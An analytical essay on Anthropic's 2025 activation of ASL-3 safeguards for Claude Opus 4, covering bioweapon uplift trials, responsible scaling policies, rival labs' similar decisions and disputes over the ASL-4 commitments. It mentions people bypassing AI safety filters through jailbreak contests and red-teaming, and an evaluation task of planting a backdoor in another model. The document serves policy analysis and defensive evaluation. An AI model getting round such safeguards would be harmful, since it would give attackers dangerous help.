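The activation looks more like marketing if Opus 4 posed little danger, and more like caution if Anthropic had good grounds for concern. Most of the useful evidence arrived after the release, too late to affect the decision. Anthropic's concern may therefore have been reasonable in May 2025 even if later studies did not confirm the danger.

### Acting without proof

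Zvi Mowshowitz gave the fullest defence of the decision in *Claude 4 You*, an instalment of his AI newsletter. He argued that a company should go by "what we can rule out, not what we can rule in". In his view, a sensible risk manager who doesn't know whether a danger exists acts as if it does until there is evidence that it doesn't. He added that Anthropic could always lower its security requirements later, but might not always be able to raise them. If someone had already stolen the model weights, for instance, better security would not bring them back.

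Mowshowitz thought Anthropic would probably conclude that Opus 4 did not need ASL-3 yet and move it back to ASL-2. He wrote that this would be "the system working as designed", because an organisation that never has to scale back excessive security probably has too little. Instead, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it had been working to improve the ASL-3 safeguards since activating them. Safeguards that are easy to remove in principle may stay in place for years if no test can show that a model is safe without them.

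Being able to change course can also be a reason to wait. One of the people behind a later laboratory trial, writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, noted that a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own servers if a study finds them too weak. A few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. The writer still wanted companies to have safeguards ready before any trial showed an urgent need, because safeguards take months to build and using them early helps developers reduce false alarms.

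Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't settle the matter. The size of the possible harm and the price of the precaution count too, and a simple break-even rule combines them. A precaution is worth taking if

probability of the harm × size of the harm × share prevented > cost.

Suppose that Opus 4 without ASL-3 would have added a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that killed 100,000 people. At $10 million per life, the harm would be $1 trillion. If the safeguards would prevent half of such attacks, they are worth

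0.0001 × $1 trillion × 0.5 = $50 million a year.

These numbers are made up, but they show that the rule can justify a precaution against something very unlikely without justifying every precaution. If the added chance were 1 in 10 million, the same safeguards would be worth only $50,000 a year. The share of attacks prevented matters just as much. If most attackers could get the same help from another company's unprotected model, Anthropic's safeguards might prevent only 5% of attacks, cutting their value from $50 million to $5 million. Most of that benefit would go to the public while Anthropic paid the cost, so a precaution can pass this test and still lose the company money.

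### What Anthropic knew in May 2025

Anthropic's most direct evidence came from a trial of bioweapons planning, described in its system card. Groups of 8 to 10 people, hired through outside firms, had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups could also use Claude, with its safeguards removed so that refusals would not hide what it could do. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric.

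The control group scored 25% on average and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. The uplift was 1.70 times with Sonnet 4 and 1.53 times with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Sonnet 4's lower uplift was one reason it stayed at ASL-2. Every participant made critical mistakes, but according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), the plans written with the Claude 4 models contained substantially fewer.

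For this trial, Anthropic set an uplift of 2.8 or less as acceptable risk and an uplift of 5 or more as significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53, within the acceptable range, but Anthropic decided this was too close to 2.8 to rule out the danger. Anthropic could have used the result to justify avoiding ASL-3, which supports the caution reading. The support is limited, because a company that wanted the stricter label could have made the same decision. Anthropic published almost nothing about how it chose the two thresholds.

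The trial was too small to give a precise answer. Anthropic reported a margin of 13 percentage points around both scores. A crude calculation using the extremes of those margins shows that the uplift could be anywhere from 1.3 (50% against 38%) to 6.3 (76% against 12%), a range that includes both lines. Treating 2.53 as a clear pass would have been hard to defend with so much uncertainty.

No model could have reached the upper line of a fivefold uplift in this trial, because the control group scored 25% and even a perfect plan would have scored only four times as much. Anthropic's alternative, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also out of reach if it means the gap between the two scores, which could be at most 0.75. A low score could therefore help to clear a model, but hardly any score could have shown that a model was dangerous.

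Anthropic also tested the models directly, with mixed results.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out the danger, above 80% indicates it | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | The same | 72% |
| Virology questions with images | The experts' average of 22.1% | Above the line, as was Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Questions about bioweapons | Matching or beating experts on 27 of 33 | Beat experts on 17 of 33 |
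| Designing virus DNA that escapes screening by DNA suppliers | A workable design that also escapes screening, for at least one virus | Never managed both |

The long virology tasks, which cover designing genetic sequences and laboratory protocols, gave the most worrying results. Opus 4 was above the upper line on one and between the lines on the other. It did slightly worse on the bioweapons questions than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had beaten the experts on 18 of them, but Anthropic considered the hand grading of this test unreliable. All of these tests were about biology, and Anthropic ran none of its own on chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, relying on government partners for those.

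Outside testers also reported mixed results. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience questioned Opus 4 over three days and noted a substantially increased risk in some parts of the process of acquiring a bioweapon. They also saw the model make critical errors that would have stopped many attackers from succeeding. American and British government institutes tested the model before release, but Anthropic's summary of their work gives no results.

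Anthropic already had one piece of contrary evidence, from a pilot study it ran in 2024. Eight people worked in a real laboratory, some of them with access to Claude, and Anthropic saw no sign that Claude helped. Everyone did surprisingly well, including the people with only the internet, which Anthropic took as a hint that hands-on skill might be less of a barrier than many experts believed. The study was too small and its protocols too basic to support much of a conclusion either way.

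Given this evidence, Anthropic's staff could not make a convincing case for ASL-2 under the rule-out standard, although the evidence did not show that Opus 4 was dangerous.

### A trial in a real laboratory

A much larger trial began five weeks after the release and ran for eight weeks, from late June to late August 2025. Active Site, a non-profit, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

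Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Massachusetts and worked on tasks resembling those needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The organisers set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

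Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 people with only the internet (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

The AI group did better on some parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059), and they succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. The researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

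They also combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis because so few people completed the harder tasks, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they planned in advance.

The low completion rates also weaken the main result. The researchers designed the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. With the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is therefore evidence against a very large benefit from AI, but it provides little evidence for or against a moderate one.

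The test also covered models other than Opus 4. The AI group could use Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 from the start and Opus 4.1 in the final week, all with the safety filters turned off. They could also use models from Google and OpenAI, and Claude accounted for only 25.7% of the AI use that the researchers measured.

Even so, Anthropic could have made a better case for leaving Opus 4 at ASL-2 if it had had this result in May 2025. For the three core laboratory tasks together, Hong and colleagues estimated an uplift of 1.32, with an upper limit of 2.35, which is below Anthropic's line of 2.8. Anthropic had derived that line from an analysis of the threat and had applied a similar one to written plans as a precaution, although it considered such plans a much weaker guide to real attacks. The case would still have had a gap, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real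 attacker would have to find.

Anthropic helped pay for this trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and some of its staff advised on the design. A company that only wanted people to believe its model was dangerous would have had little reason to fund a study that might suggest otherwise.

### Why a computer-based study found larger gains

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported a much more alarming result in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a little more than threefold. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. On a test of practical virology problems, novices with AI scored 27.7%, while experts without AI scored 22.2%.

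Opus 4 came out halfway through this study. Only 11% of the participants used it, and it made no significant difference to the results. The study is good evidence about what AI models in 2025 could do for novices at a computer, but poor evidence about Opus 4 in particular.

The two studies differ mainly in what participants had to do with the AI's help. In a computer-based test, an AI model can supply the finished answer. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so many participants could have improved their scores by copying. In a laboratory, people have to carry out the instructions themselves, avoid contaminating their samples and recognise unhealthy cells. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

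Mistakes also matter more in a laboratory than in a test, because a wrong DNA sequence can ruin days of work. The models often produced wrong sequences in the DNA assembly task, and novices often can't spot such errors, though an expert might. The two studies also measured success differently. An average over many questions can reveal small improvements, whereas the laboratory trial's main measure counted only people who finished all three tasks.

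Neither study separates the effect of Opus 4 from that of other models or covers the whole route from an idea to an attack. The laboratory sessions totalled at most 156 hours, whereas Anthropic's threshold assumes attackers with funding and up to a year. The METR essay warned that the trial might underestimate what AI can do in practice, since many participants may have been slow to learn how to use it. For example, 40% never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong. But participants who used AI more were no more successful at growing cells.

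### How much harm could an unprotected model do?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave the most specific estimate. In *When is it important that open weight models aren't released*, he guessed that releasing models that anyone can download and modify, and that can significantly help amateurs make bioweapons, would kill about 100,000 people a year, averaged over all possible outcomes. In most years nobody would die. Nearly all of the average comes from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID, which he said had killed around 30 million people.

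Greenblatt thought these models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". A 0.1% increase would mean 30,000 expected deaths, so his total depends on a higher probability or on some chance of a pandemic much worse than COVID. He called the estimate quite uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many bioterrorists are even slightly competent. At $1 million to $10 million per life, the expected damage would be $100 billion to $1 trillion a year.

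These figures do not apply directly to Opus 4, because Anthropic kept the weights private, had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and did not know whether it was above the threshold. If there was a 10% chance that it was, and releasing it under ASL-2 would then have done 1% as much harm as an open release, Greenblatt's lower figure of $100 billion falls to $100 million a year. Safeguards that prevented half of that harm would be worth $50 million, the same as in the earlier example. The 10% and the 1% are guesses, and a sceptic could reasonably choose much smaller numbers.

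Greenblatt also doubted that other companies' models were safe. He thought it "quite plausible" that OpenAI's o3 could help amateurs to this degree, and put the chance at perhaps 35% if users got the best out of it. If he was right, Anthropic was sensible to worry and its rivals were careless, but the safeguards on Opus 4 would have prevented less harm because an attacker could have used o3 instead. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of the people with AI reported no difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. Too few of them used Opus 4 for this to be a test of ASL-3, but it suggests that attackers had alternatives.

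### Reasons to doubt the threat

Some sceptics doubt that many terrorists would try to make a bioweapon. A commenter on Greenblatt's essay recalled a contest in which the security writer Bruce Schneier collected ideas for doing enormous damage with few resources. Many of the ideas needed no bioweapon, yet terrorists rarely attempt anything like them. Greenblatt agreed that this lowers the risk substantially, but replied that his estimate requires only a small number of slightly competent attempts, and that a widely reported incident could inspire others.

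Greenblatt also worried that his own essay might draw terrorists' attention to AI. The same concern applies to Anthropic's warning, which reached a national magazine. If the danger was real, publicising it carried some risk, which has to be weighed against the benefit of alerting other companies and governments.

Another doubt is that making a virus takes tacit knowledge, which people pick up by practice and find hard to put into words. The Active Site trial partly supports this view, since about 95% of the people with AI did not complete the core tasks. But more than half of the internet group grew cells, which researchers had expected to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge. The DNA assembly task, which depends more on planning and choosing the right sequences, was much harder, and better AI models could plausibly help with that.

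Critics also question the tests. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg started from the activation and asked how Anthropic had reached its conclusion. Hong and colleagues cite them for the point that biology benchmarks don't show whether someone can carry out a procedure in a real laboratory. A 2023 experiment compared attack plans that people wrote with and without AI and found no significant difference. Anthropic replied that AI models had become much better since then. It also placed the risk "firmly in the category of low-probability/high-impact scenarios" and acknowledged that its staff disagreed about how large the risk was.

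### Reasonable at the time, but still unconfirmed

Outside experts shared Anthropic's concern in 2025. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the result of the Active Site trial. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, so a typical forecaster expected AI to more than double the success rate. The virologists were the least accurate, forecasting 30% and 40%.

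Anthropic's fear that its new model might help novices in a laboratory was therefore in line with informed opinion. The company also had no quick way to test this. According to METR, the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The essay's author thought someone should have run such a trial sooner. AI companies, including Anthropic, could therefore have done more before 2025 to reduce the uncertainty that justified the precaution.

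The result made the forecasters slightly less worried. The researchers had asked them how likely people were to cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 who answered again after seeing the result, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The forecasters gave a median of 0.7% when asked to imagine a future trial in which AI made success five times as likely. Parry and colleagues found that most forecasters treated the laboratory result as relevant but far from decisive.

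Anthropic came to a similar view. In February 2026, nine months after the activation, it wrote that biological risk was in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high either. The results of laboratory trials "remain ambiguous", and more powerful models are available by the time a trial ends. Anthropic admitted that its uncertainty had also weakened its case for asking other companies and governments to act.

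Anthropic itself still had no compelling evidence of a high risk. This doesn't make the decision unreasonable, because the May 2025 test results support its limited claim. They also make it hard to believe that Anthropic invented the doubt for publicity. But nobody has shown that Opus 4 was above the threshold, or that the safeguards prevented an attack.

Outsiders also learn less from the phrase "we can't rule it out" than they did in May 2025, when Anthropic applied it to Opus 4 but not to Sonnet 4 or any earlier model. Once every strong model passes the quick tests, a company can truthfully say the same about each new release.

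## Did the decision show that if-then commitments work?

Even if Opus 4 was never dangerous, the activation could show that a written promise can change what an AI company does. For that to be true, the policy must have led Anthropic to build safeguards it would not have built anyway, and Anthropic must have applied them when its rule called for them. Supporters also hoped that other companies would do the same.

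### Did the policy produce the safeguards?

The most detailed evidence comes from Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies (RSPs) and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its RSP. He published his account in February 2026, when Anthropic adopted a third version of the policy, which he had led the work on. He is not neutral, because he works for Anthropic, is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, and was defending the new version against critics. But he also describes what went wrong with the old policy, and his account is detailed enough to show how a written policy could have affected people's daily work.

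Karnofsky describes the RSP as a forcing function, meaning that it pushes an organisation to do work it might otherwise put off. Once a company has said publicly that going ahead without a certain safeguard would be unsafe, its leaders will be embarrassed if the safeguard isn't ready. On this account, a promise can be useful even if the company can break it.

According to Karnofsky, researchers prioritized the Constitutional Classifiers largely because the RSP created pressure to make Claude resist jailbreaks. Engineers also had to build these filters into the systems that serve customers, keep them fast and cheap to run, and adapt those systems whenever the filters changed. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked, and decide who should get an exemption. Anthropic also had to get the companies that offer Claude on their own platforms to run the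 same filters.

Many of the people involved were busy with other things and had their own opinions about what was dangerous. The RSP gave them a goal that the leadership had publicly endorsed, and the Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with the relevant departments. Karnofsky believes that without something very like the RSP, some teams would have cared about jailbreaks and others wouldn't, and the protection would have been weak because it depends on many things going right at once. Outsiders can't check what would have happened without the policy, but his view is plausible because it is hard to get several departments to cooperate.

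The policy also led Anthropic to write its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which explained to its board and the public why the company thought the filters and related measures met the standard. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, says that gathering the information in one place showed staff where the weaknesses were. The report also discouraged staff from weakening the safeguards later. When someone proposed changing the filters or granting an exemption, a colleague would often point out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in the next update. The pressure was mild, since Anthropic could still go ahead, but it applied to small decisions that outsiders would never hear about. Anthropic found the exercise useful enough to require broader risk reports every three to six months under the new policy.

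The safeguards were a real improvement but fell well short of full protection. When Anthropic first made the commitment, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak. It later held a public contest in which people tried to get an early version of the filters to let through answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the filters on the first question, only four managed all eight, and they needed an estimated 50 hours on average. Anthropic warned that the filters on its products might be easier to beat, because they were smaller and designed to block fewer harmless requests. In a six-hour test that Mowshowitz described, FAR.AI, a research group that tests AI safeguards, then got past the input filter on Opus 4 with what it called a simple, repeatable trick.

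Karnofsky thinks the effect on security was more mixed. The RSP led Anthropic to expand its security work faster and to put a lot of effort into limiting how quickly data can leave its systems. He worries that this took attention away from duller improvements that would protect against more kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it had to stop even technically skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the model weights, while others thought it required less.

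He is also unsure whether the work that the forcing function produced was worth the effort. It made Claude very resistant to jailbreaks on a few weapons topics, but the same people might have done more good by making Claude somewhat harder to misuse on a wider range of subjects.

Comparing Anthropic with its rivals gives his account some outside support. Just after the release, Greenblatt wrote that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely as Opus 4 to be above the ASL-3 threshold but had much worse protections. If Greenblatt was right, building a model this capable was not enough to make a company install strong filters in spring 2025.

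But OpenAI and Google already had if-then policies of their own, so having a policy wasn't enough either. Anthropic's rule-out standard may have made the difference, because it required the company to act even when it was unsure of the danger. Or Anthropic may have employed more people who worried about bioweapons and would have pushed for the filters anyway. Karnofsky himself thinks these policies depend on having some staff who take them seriously. The RSP probably helped such people get their way sooner and across more of the company, which is a smaller effect than making an indifferent company careful.

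### Did Anthropic act when its rule called for it?

Mowshowitz had no doubt that "Anthropic has passed this test." The test, for him, was whether a company facing a possible danger would follow the spirit of its policy or look for a technical reason not to apply its precautions. Anthropic had such a reason, the result of its planning trial, but applied the safeguards anyway. Mowshowitz also credited the company with preparing them before there was a "smoking gun".

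The objection is that Anthropic set the test, judged its own performance and could rewrite the test at any time. It had narrowed one of the security requirements earlier that month, and Mowshowitz complained about the timing in the same article.

Anthropic's judgment of its own filters shows how much room for interpretation this left. The RSP required safeguards that would make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic acknowledged that this had more than one reasonable interpretation. It took the phrase to require identifying the most likely ways AI could help someone make and use a weapon, and putting significant obstacles in place. It rejected stricter interpretations, which would have required it to guard against every route to harm or stop every attack, partly because the burden would be out of proportion to the benefits.

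This interpretation is sensible, since no filter stops everything. Anthropic's existing filters could also satisfy it, and the company concluded that they did. It published only a redacted version of its reasoning, leaving out details that might help attackers or reveal company secrets, so outside readers can follow the argument but can't fully check it.

Anthropic may also have acted late. Greenblatt doubted that it could rule out the danger for Sonnet 4 or for other models weaker than Opus 4. The test results partly support him, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already done about as well as Opus 4 on the bioweapons questions, though it helped novices much less. Outsiders can't say which model first needed ASL-3 because Anthropic's list of worrying abilities is private.

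The conditions in May 2025 made it fairly easy to admit doubt. By contrast, Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models were still below the next thresholds up. If staff had concluded that a model was past one of those, the old RSP would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down, because it could not have put the safeguards for that level in place. He doesn't think the pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgments, but he was glad to be rid of it.

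If-then commitments have a weakness when the company that made the promise also decides whether the condition has been met. The more burdensome a safeguard would be, the more reason staff have to conclude that the model doesn't need it. Opus 4 did little to test Anthropic's honesty on this point, because the company could say it was unsure whether the model needed the stricter safeguards and still release it.

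### Did other companies follow?

OpenAI took a very similar step eight weeks later, on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. But it treated the model as having "High capability" in biology and chemistry, the level at which its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI had never done this before, according to the Transformer newsletter article *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. An OpenAI staff member quoted by Fortune (2025) said that releasing the model without such protections would have been "deeply irresponsible".

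OpenAI's safeguards also resembled Anthropic's. A fast filter checks whether a conversation concerns biology. If it does, a second, more capable model assesses whether the answer would help someone make a weapon, and the system can block the answer. In OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult examples, the second model caught 84% of the dangerous content. OpenAI also bans users who seek help with bioweapons, and it invited researchers to look for universal jailbreaks.

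Outsiders tested the safeguards before the release. The UK's AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions, and OpenAI patched them. FAR.AI found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours, but considered the product more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a similar way. *Risky Business*, published by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence and recommended that other developers do the same. OpenAI then took the same approach with GPT-5.

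Google followed on 1 August. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that the model had enough technical knowledge in some weapons scenarios to reach an "early warning" level, an alert set to go off as a model approaches the level the company considers dangerous. Google DeepMind had not yet decided whether the model had reached the dangerous level, but it added safeguards as a precaution.

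| | Claude Opus 4 | ChatGPT Agent | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 22 May 2025 | 17 July 2025 | 1 August 2025 |
| What the company said about the weapons risk | It could not rule out that the model was above the threshold | It had no definitive evidence that the model was above the threshold | The model had set off an early warning, and the final assessment was still open |
| Main protections against misuse | Real-time filters, monitoring of past conversations, rewards for reporting jailbreaks | Two-stage real-time filters, account bans, a bug bounty for jailbreaks | Measures to prevent dangerous answers, monitoring, limits on abusive accounts |
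| Outcome | Released | Released | Released |

Within ten weeks, three leading companies had each added safeguards to a new model because of a danger none of them claimed to have proved. It is much harder to show that Anthropic caused the other two decisions.

Anthropic wrote that its RSP encouraged other companies to adopt similar standards, but the only evidence it offered was that they acted after it did. It noted that some had since installed filters like its own. It also wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies "within a few months" of the first RSP, although Google DeepMind's came out in May 2024, eight months later.

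OpenAI may well have acted for its own reasons. It wrote that its previous models had been "on the cusp" of the High level, so it expected to reach that level. The British testers first attacked an earlier version of the safeguards on o3, which means that OpenAI was building them before ChatGPT Agent was ready. Such systems take months to develop, so OpenAI is very unlikely to have started from nothing after 22 May. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were also improving at about the same time, and both companies consulted SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, so they were likely to reach similar conclusions.

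Anthropic's example could still have made the decision easier for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By July, OpenAI's leaders had seen a competitor admit this kind of doubt about its best model and go on selling it. Google DeepMind used the same phrase as Anthropic, "more detailed study is required", though any cautious company might have written that. Only people inside OpenAI and Google know how much the companies discussed Anthropic's decision.

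If the three companies acted independently, Anthropic deserves less credit as a leader, but the evidence for if-then commitments is stronger, because there are three separate cases rather than one that two companies imitated. Each company had written down a threshold in advance, found that a model was close to it, and added safeguards without waiting for proof.

### How strong are the promises that other companies have made?

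By November 2025 at least 12 companies had published or announced policies of this kind, more than half of them that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The report also cites a study which found that AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently and had done worst at securing their model weights, which is half of what ASL-3 is supposed to achieve.

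The policies are mostly vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. These standards are harsh for a young industry, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores don't just reflect how hard the subject is.

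The weak points are the ones that matter for judging the activation. Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps like pausing development. All scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. But Anthropic was the only company to describe in detail something like an executive responsible for risk. The study scored written promises rather than behaviour, so a company could be more or less careful than its document suggests.

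Stelling and colleagues conclude that these policies may be more useful for improving a company's own risk management than for holding it to account. This fits well with Karnofsky's account. He credits the RSP with setting priorities and getting departments to cooperate, but he doesn't claim that it let outsiders force Anthropic to do anything.

Laws could change that. Anthropic points to California, New York and the European Union, where new rules require developers of the most advanced AI to publish policies for managing catastrophic risks. California's law, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own policy, but it is unclear what would count as a violation. If a company can satisfy a promise in several ways, a court may find it as hard as the public does to decide whether the company kept that promise.

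More recent ratings are less encouraging. Seven experts graded nine companies for the *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. They gave Anthropic's safety framework the highest grade, a B-, followed by a C+ for OpenAI's and a C for Google DeepMind's. Four of the nine had published no framework. The institute can't verify what companies report about themselves, and it lets each expert decide how to weigh each kind of evidence.

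The experts worried most about whether the promises would last. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. Anthropic had given up its commitment to pause on its own, and one reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the findings as a sign that the companies' voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement. Anthropic had hoped for a race to the top, and to some extent the bioweapon filters started one. But companies can also imitate each other's retreats, and several now have policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors don't apply similar ones.

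The experts also reported that no company had run trials of how much its flagship model helps people with dangerous tasks. Anthropic's trial of this kind on Opus 4 gave it some of its strongest grounds for activating ASL-3. Without such trials, companies have less evidence for deciding whether a threshold is near.

### What can a single case prove?

Anthropic had the promised safeguards in place by the day of the launch in May 2025, so the public did not see it act on its promise to hold a model back until they were ready. Anthropic was still finishing the safeguards earlier that month and may have delayed the release by a few days or weeks, but there is no public evidence that it did.

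How much this matters depends on what the commitments are for. The Carnegie Endowment describes the willingness to delay as part of the promise, and by that definition the activation did not test the hardest part. Karnofsky says getting companies to pause voluntarily was never a central goal. He wanted policies that would make companies work harder on safeguards, try out practices that governments could later require, and build agreement about the risks. He doesn't expect any leading AI company to slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. By his standard the ASL-3 filters count as a success, though he calls it a partial one.

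In May 2025, Anthropic declared that its best model might have crossed a danger threshold, although no law required it to. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon made similar declarations. Anthropic's decision refutes one strong form of scepticism, that no company would ever make such a declaration because it would always find a reason to say the threshold was further off.

The decision is much weaker evidence of what companies will do when a promise is hard to keep. Anthropic said it was able to adopt ASL-3 at "reasonable costs". OpenAI and Google DeepMind also released their models, so their decisions are more examples of the same easy situation. Even many such cases would be little evidence of what a company would do if its safeguards were a year from completion and its competitors were about to launch.

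## Did Anthropic relax its rules before applying them?

The version of the RSP that Anthropic applied to Opus 4 was eight days old when the model came out. Critics soon noticed that the company had recently weakened two of its promises. On 31 March 2025 it withdrew a 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. On 14 May it narrowed the range of employees it had to protect the model weights against. Anthropic published both changes but called them minor, and the second led to suspicion that the company had briefly been breaking its own rules.

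### The promise to define ASL-4

In its first RSP, Anthropic defined the safety levels ASL-2 and ASL-3 and said it would "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". It did not try to define every future level at once because it expected that definitions written too early would not last. It compared the task to "building the airplane while flying it".

A more detailed passage made the promise stricter. Before training a model beyond the point where it triggered the ASL-3 tests, Anthropic would describe both the abilities that required ASL-4 and the "warning sign" evaluations for detecting them. A model should start to pass these evaluations shortly before it becomes dangerous, so that the developer has time to react.

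The 2023 policy gave an example of such a test for ASL-3. It listed five computer tasks to check whether a model could act on its own. One was to plant a hidden backdoor in another AI model. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and it would reach the warning threshold if it passed half the tasks. Anthropic called the tasks placeholders, but setting a pass mark in advance makes it harder for a company to see a worrying result and then decide that it is acceptable.

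On launch day, the journalist Garrison Lovely reported in his newsletter, Obsolete, that Anthropic was treating Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model without having publicly defined ASL-4. The company had nevertheless announced that the model did not need ASL-4. Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, made the same charge more angrily that day, writing that Anthropic had "quietly walked back" the commitment less than two months earlier and that this was "not at all the behavior of a responsible AI company".

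In response, an Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had redefined AI Safety Levels. An Anthropic employee told Samin that his claim was false, because the current policy clearly specified the ASL-4 thresholds and the company had tested Opus 4 against them before release.

The employee was largely right about the thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) includes a threshold called CBRN-4 for models that could substantially help a state weapons programme. The policy defines such help as enabling a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to nearly match a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. Anthropic expected such a model to need ASL-4.

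But the other threshold the employee named, AI R&D-4, requires only ASL-3 security and a written argument that the company has dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. A model reaches that threshold when it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. AI R&D-5, which covers models that dramatically speed up AI progress, requires at least ASL-4 security. The numbering is confusing, so the employee could easily have made an honest mistake.

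Anthropic had set the thresholds, but Lovely pointed out that its 2023 promise had also covered warning-sign evaluations. Anthropic did run tests for the higher thresholds, and according to its employee the system card described them all. But Anthropic had promised to define the tests before training, and the system card came out with the model. Anthropic may have settled on its tests and pass marks much earlier, but outsiders can't check whether it did.

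Anthropic also hadn't specified what ASL-4 would consist of. Since October 2024 the term had meant a set of safeguards, and Anthropic wrote only that it planned to explain them in a future update. But it had described models that would need those safeguards, so Samin and the employee could both find support in the policy, depending on what they meant by "define ASL-4".

### How the promise disappeared

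Anthropic's spokesperson said the October 2024 revision had made the old promise obsolete, which is only partly true. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company stopped specifying its tests in advance, saying that such tests could miss new risks or be too strict, and that its most accurate tests changed often. But it still promised to add the ASL-4 thresholds to the policy, and to check any model that needed ASL-3 against them before deploying it. It kept both promises. Anthropic did not explicitly give up the original commitment until March 2025.

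| Version | What Anthropic promised about ASL-4 | What it told readers about the change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | To define the dangerous abilities and the warning-sign tests before training past the ASL-3 trigger | Not applicable |
| October 2024 | To add ASL-4 thresholds to the policy and check models against them before deployment | The changelog explained the end of prespecified tests but did not mention the ASL-4 promise |
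| March 2025 | To reconsider all the thresholds whenever it moved to stricter safeguards | The changelog stated that the old commitment was gone, but the summary on the website mentioned only the new one |

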